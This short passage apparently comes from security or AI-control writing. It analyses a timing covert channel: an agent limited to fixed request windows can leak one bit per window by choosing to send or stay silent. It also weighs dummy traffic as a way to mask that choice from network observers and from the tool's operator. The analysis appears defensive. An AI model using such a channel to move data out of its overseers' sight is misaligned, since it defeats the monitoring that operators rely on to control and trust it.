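With fixed windows alone, an agent that may send one request per minute can still leak one bit per minute by sending or staying silent. Sending a dummy request in every empty window would hide that choice from someone watching the network. The tool's operator could still see it, unless the dummy requests also looked real after decryption.
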